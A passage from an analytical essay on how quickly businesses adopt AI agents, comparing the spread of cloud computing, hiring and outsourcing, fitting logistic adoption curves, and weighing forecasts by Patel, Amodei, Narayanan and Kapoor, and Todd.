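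Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. They dismiss a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, partly because the service took about another year to reach 200 million.

That last point looks weaker now, since Evans reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025. The distinction between access and use has held up better. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan put generative AI's share of US work hours at 0.5% to 3.5%, and even the more recent estimate of about 5% is small for something so many people have tried.

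The theory is more useful for predicting the order of events than their dates. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world in a particular future year, and say that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. A forecaster who accepts their argument should expect use to lag behind capability, but still has to find out by how much.

### Is slow adoption an excuse for weak AI?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the opposite view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismissing slow diffusion as "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He argued that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow, good applicants are hard to tell from bad ones, and a bad choice is expensive. An AI worker should be much easier to take on, because it could read all the company's messages and files in minutes, and a company that had checked one copy could add more. He concluded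 that companies weren't buying AI labour on a huge scale because the AI couldn't yet do the work.

Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), put this argument to Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei answered that a programmer can start using Claude Code almost immediately, but large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups. Lawyers have to approve it, the IT department has to set up accounts, and it has to pass security and compliance checks. Senior managers need a reason to spend perhaps $50 million, and then have to explain to the managers below them how 3,000 developers will get it. Some customers found the product so useful that they took shortcuts in procurement. Amodei therefore expected adoption to be faster than for any earlier technology, but not instant. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive one or two years, or possibly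 as many as five, after AI reaches the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center".

Anthropic's spending suggests that Amodei means it when he blames customers' paperwork for slow adoption, though that explanation is also convenient for a seller. AI companies have to reserve data centres a year or two in advance. Amodei told Patel that if Anthropic bought enough computing power for $1 trillion in annual revenue and took in only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, so it buys less. If he were sure that customers would adopt AI instantly, he would presumably buy more.

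The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sided with Amodei, saying that installing Claude Code is easy and the hard part is persuading people to try it. He expected that even if AI companies never released another model, businesses would automate most of the tasks that office workers now do on computers within ten years. If weak AI were the only obstacle, he argued, businesses would have little left to gain without new models. Amodei had made a similar claim in 2025 to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He said that a single large company could gain billions of dollars even if models stopped improving, but that an organisation of 10,000 or 100,000 people takes time to change.

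Patel and Amodei disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. In the interview, Patel accepted that friction could cause a slight slowdown. He objected mainly to people who say AI could already do most jobs if only companies would adopt it, which Amodei doesn't claim.

The remaining question is partly how to classify delays. For example, the refund agent doesn't know about the clerks' unwritten exception for kettles. Patel would say that the agent can't learn on the job, while the shop's manager might say that nobody has had time to write the instructions. These explanations lead to different forecasts. A model that learned from colleagues could remove the delay at every company within months, but companies that have to write instructions will remove it one department at a time.

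Patel's comparison also leaves out the help employers have when they hire people, such as standard contracts, employment law, references and managers with years of experience supervising people. Employers are still working out the equivalents for agents. A bad agent's mistakes can also spread further than a bad clerk's, because every copy of the agent makes them.

In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He changed his view mainly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics and evidence that it was already speeding up AI research. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under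 1% in February.

This change of mind was about capability, not friction. Eleven days later, Patel still wrote in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current AIs were worse than humans at almost everything. GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems but couldn't replace Patel's video editor. Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). If Patel is right about friction, agents will spread widely soon after they become capable enough, but the cloud's history can't help forecast whether that will be in 2030 or 2040.

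### Four possible comparisons

The cloud is only one of the precedents a forecaster could use, and the table shows what to expect from each. These predictions are judgements based on how each kind of adoption works.

| Comparison | What it shares with agents | What it predicts | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud migration | The same departments check many of the same suppliers | Many firms start within a few years, but moving most of the work takes decades | Agents can start without moving old software |
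| Hiring | The newcomer does a job and needs access, instructions and supervision | A few months for each job, wherever the agent is good enough | Companies have much more experience of managing people |
| Outsourcing | The company hands over a whole process and has to explain it | Routine, high-volume work goes first, and sensitive work stays in-house | A contractor's staff can use their own judgement, and the contractor may accept more liability |
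| Software that staff buy themselves | One person can start without asking anyone | Very fast spread among individuals, with little change to departments | Staff can't give an agent access to systems they don't control |

The right comparison depends on the kind of agent. Coding agents have spread much like software that staff buy themselves, with programmers adopting them first. Amodei told Collison that programmers adopt AI quickly because they are close, socially and technically, to the people who build it. He also says start-ups adopt before large companies, while surveys find large companies well ahead of small ones. Both can be true, because the start-ups that adopt early are full of programmers, and such start-ups are only a small part of all small firms.

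For the refund agent, outsourcing is probably the closest match. A shop that hands its refunds to an outside call centre has to write down its policy, including the exception for kettles, decide how much the contractor may pay out without asking, and check a sample of the results. It needs to do nearly the same work for an agent. After that, adding capacity is easier with an agent, because the supplier doesn't have to recruit and train more people.

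Hiring would be the better comparison if agents could learn a job by doing it. The cloud comparison fits best when a company wants agents throughout its operations, because that requires many departments to change and depends on a central budget. A forecast that uses one comparison for all agents will probably underestimate how quickly they spread in programming and overestimate how quickly they spread in the accounts department.

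### What an adoption curve can show

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

share = *c* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t* is the year, *c* is the highest share the technology will reach, *t*₀ is the year when it reaches half of that, and *k* is how fast the technology spreads. A one-off delay makes *t*₀ later, a pace limit lowers *k*, and a ceiling lowers *c*.

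Eurostat's figures for firms that pay for any cloud service, 17.8% in 2014 and 52.7% in 2025, are enough to estimate the pace if every firm will eventually use the cloud (*c* = 1). On a logistic curve, the odds of use (users divided by non-users) then grow by the same percentage every year. They were 0.178 ÷ 0.822 = 0.217 in 2014 and 0.527 ÷ 0.473 = 1.114 in 2025, so

*k* = ln(1.114 ÷ 0.217) ÷ 11 ≈ 0.15 a year.

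A rise from 10% to 90% is an 81-fold increase in the odds, from 1/9 to 9. At this pace, that takes about 30 years (ln 81 ÷ 0.149), from roughly 2009 to 2039.

The next table shows how each kind of friction changes the result. Every case except the late start begins with a 10% share in year 0.

| Case | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud's pace (*k* = 0.15) | 15 | 29 |
| The same pace, starting two years later | 17 | 31 |
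| Pace a third lower (*k* = 0.10) | 22 | 44 |
| Half the pace (*k* = 0.075) | 29 | 59 |
| The cloud's pace with a ceiling of 60% | 21 | Never |
| Twice the pace (*k* = 0.30) | 7 | 15 |

Starting two years late delays every point on the curve by two years. Lowering the pace by a third delays the halfway point by seven years and the 90% point by 15 years. A company or government that wants agents to spread should therefore worry more about a shortage of people who can install and check them than about a slow first purchase.

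A late start adds proportionally more time when a technology spreads fast. The share of EU firms using any kind of AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, which gives a *k* of about 0.53 if *c* = 1. At that pace, the share would go from 10% to 90% in about eight years, and a two-year delay would add a quarter to that time. But two years of data are a weak basis for a forecast, and *k* fell from 0.58 in the first year to 0.47 in the second. McKinsey's surveys of agents are even harder to extrapolate, because between 2025 and 2026 *k* was about 0.6 for large organisations and roughly zero for smaller ones.

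Anthropic's use of Claude in its own research suggests how fast adoption can be with very little friction. Going from 1% to 26% in six months implies a *k* of about 7, or seven months from 10% to 90%. Few companies will come close, since Anthropic makes the model, employs experts in using it and doesn't have to buy it from anyone. Claude also improved during those months, so the rise doesn't measure adoption alone.

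The ceiling is the hardest part of the curve to estimate. With a ceiling of 100% (*c* = 1), the cloud curve gives 45.3% for 2023, exactly what Eurostat found. But a ceiling of 80% fits nearly as well, giving 46.2%. By 2035, the first curve reaches 83% and the second 73%.

The error can be much larger. CIOs surveyed by Goldman Sachs reported that 4% of their applications were in the public cloud in December 2014 and 31% in March 2023. A logistic curve through those two points, with *c* = 1, gives 53% for May 2026, and the CIOs' own forecast was 51%. Both forecasts assumed continued growth, but the actual figure was 27%.

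Limits on adoption can also rise. Hashimoto recalls people saying that real businesses would never use the cloud, then that the largest companies wouldn't, then regulated companies, then governments. Each group eventually used it. Similar claims about agents, such as that they will always need a person to approve their work, may also be true only of current products.

### How much to discount companies' plans

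Goldman Sachs published both companies' plans and their results, so the two can be compared. In four of the forecasts made between December 2016 and March 2023, companies planned increases of 20, 16, 19 and 20 percentage points over three years, or 75 in total. The actual changes were 5, 3, 8 and −4 points, which add up to 12, about a sixth of the planned total.

The large companies in IBM's survey planned to add about 460 agents each over the following year or so, and this correction would cut that to a sixth, or about 75. But in December 2014, Goldman Sachs's CIOs planned an increase of 5 points, and the actual increase was 15. If agents are at the stage the cloud had reached then, the companies in IBM's survey will add three times as many agents as they planned, or nearly 1,400 each. The cloud's record supports both corrections, so a forecaster first has to decide which period is the better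 match.

The early period may be the better match because agents still do a small share of companies' work, as the cloud did in 2014. Companies' plans for agents will probably also be less reliable than their plans for migration were, and could prove too high or too low. A company that planned to move an application to Amazon knew roughly what it would be renting three years later, while a company that plans an agent today may install it with a much better model. Software makers can also add agents to products that companies already use, which increases adoption without the buyer planning it.

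CIOs' forecasts for language models show some evidence of the familiar over-optimism too. In 2024, Morgan Stanley found that 30% of CIOs at big companies didn't expect to deploy a language model before 2026. *The AI summer* suggested that even this was optimistic, given the cloud's record. By September 2025, about 40% had nothing planned until at least 2026, according to Evans. Some plans had apparently slipped, although the change could be chance if each survey had only about 100 respondents, as Morgan Stanley's cloud surveys did.

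### Forecasts of AI that were too low

Most people who forecast AI itself have recently made the opposite mistake and underestimated its progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

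| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
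| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The errors get smaller towards the bottom of the table, as the measures move from AI's capabilities to its effects. Forecasters badly underestimated AI's test scores, underestimated its use by less, and were right about its effect on the wider economy. We would expect this pattern if friction slows adoption. It also means that when test scores beat expectations, forecasters should raise their adoption estimates by a smaller amount.

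Still, use grew faster than most people expected. Amodei guessed in February 2026 that Anthropic's growth, then about tenfold a year, would slow somewhat during the year. Todd puts its annualised revenue at around $65 billion in September, more than the roughly $55 billion that tenfold growth would have produced. *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its aggressive assumptions, had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion by then. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* predicted that AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and they may well do so several years early.

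Progress was unusually fast over these 18 months, which makes cautious forecasts look too low. But Todd's forecast that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 now looks too high.

Todd also suggests that when AI company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it to take six to 18. This rule works less well for adoption, because a prediction can come true at one company long before it does elsewhere. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and many of its customers, but he didn't say it had happened everywhere.

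### When friction costs more than overcoming it

A company puts up with friction as long as removing it costs more than it is worth. Suppose the retail chain had to spend $1 million on security reviews, connections and written procedures to install agents in one department, and the agents would save it $300,000 a year. Recovering the money would take more than three years, so the project can wait. If a better model raises the saving to $900,000 a year, the chain recovers its money in about 13 months, and managers have a good reason to press the lawyers to work faster. Amodei told Collison that pharmaceutical companies often value a much more capable model about ten times as highly as the previous one.

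But better models can also be a reason to wait. If next year's agents will cost only $600,000 to install, the chain gains $400,000 by waiting and loses $300,000 in savings, so it should wait. If the agents would save it $900,000 a year, waiting would leave it $500,000 worse off. Improving models may therefore delay projects with modest benefits while speeding up the most valuable ones. The cloud created less pressure to move quickly, because moving an application rarely saved enough to make a year's delay that costly.

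Competition adds to the pressure to adopt a technology when customers can see the difference it makes. The chief executive of a large US bank told Hashimoto that the main reason people switched banks was a better mobile app, which was why the bank was spending so much on cloud services and software engineers. Customers don't notice where the bank keeps its old ledger, so the bank had much less reason to move it to the cloud. This may partly explain why the cloud's share of workloads stalled. Agents could affect more of what customers notice, including how quickly a shop pays a refund and, if the savings on wages are large enough, its prices.

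Competition can also spread agents without making anyone much better off. Narayanan and Kapoor point to legal services, where firms may use AI mainly to outdo each other. If one side's lawyers use agents to file twice as many documents, the other side needs agents to read them.

Even strong pressure can't remove every delay. Amodei told Collison that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to write clinical trial reports. A report that normally took about nine weeks took Claude five minutes, and then a person needed a few days to check it. The company had strong reasons to adopt the tool, but a faster model would save it only part of those five minutes, because a person would still have to check the report.

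Organisations without rivals, such as tax offices and air traffic control services, can usually put up with friction for much longer than a shop can, because they won't lose their users to a faster competitor. They may still feel pressure from budgets or the public.
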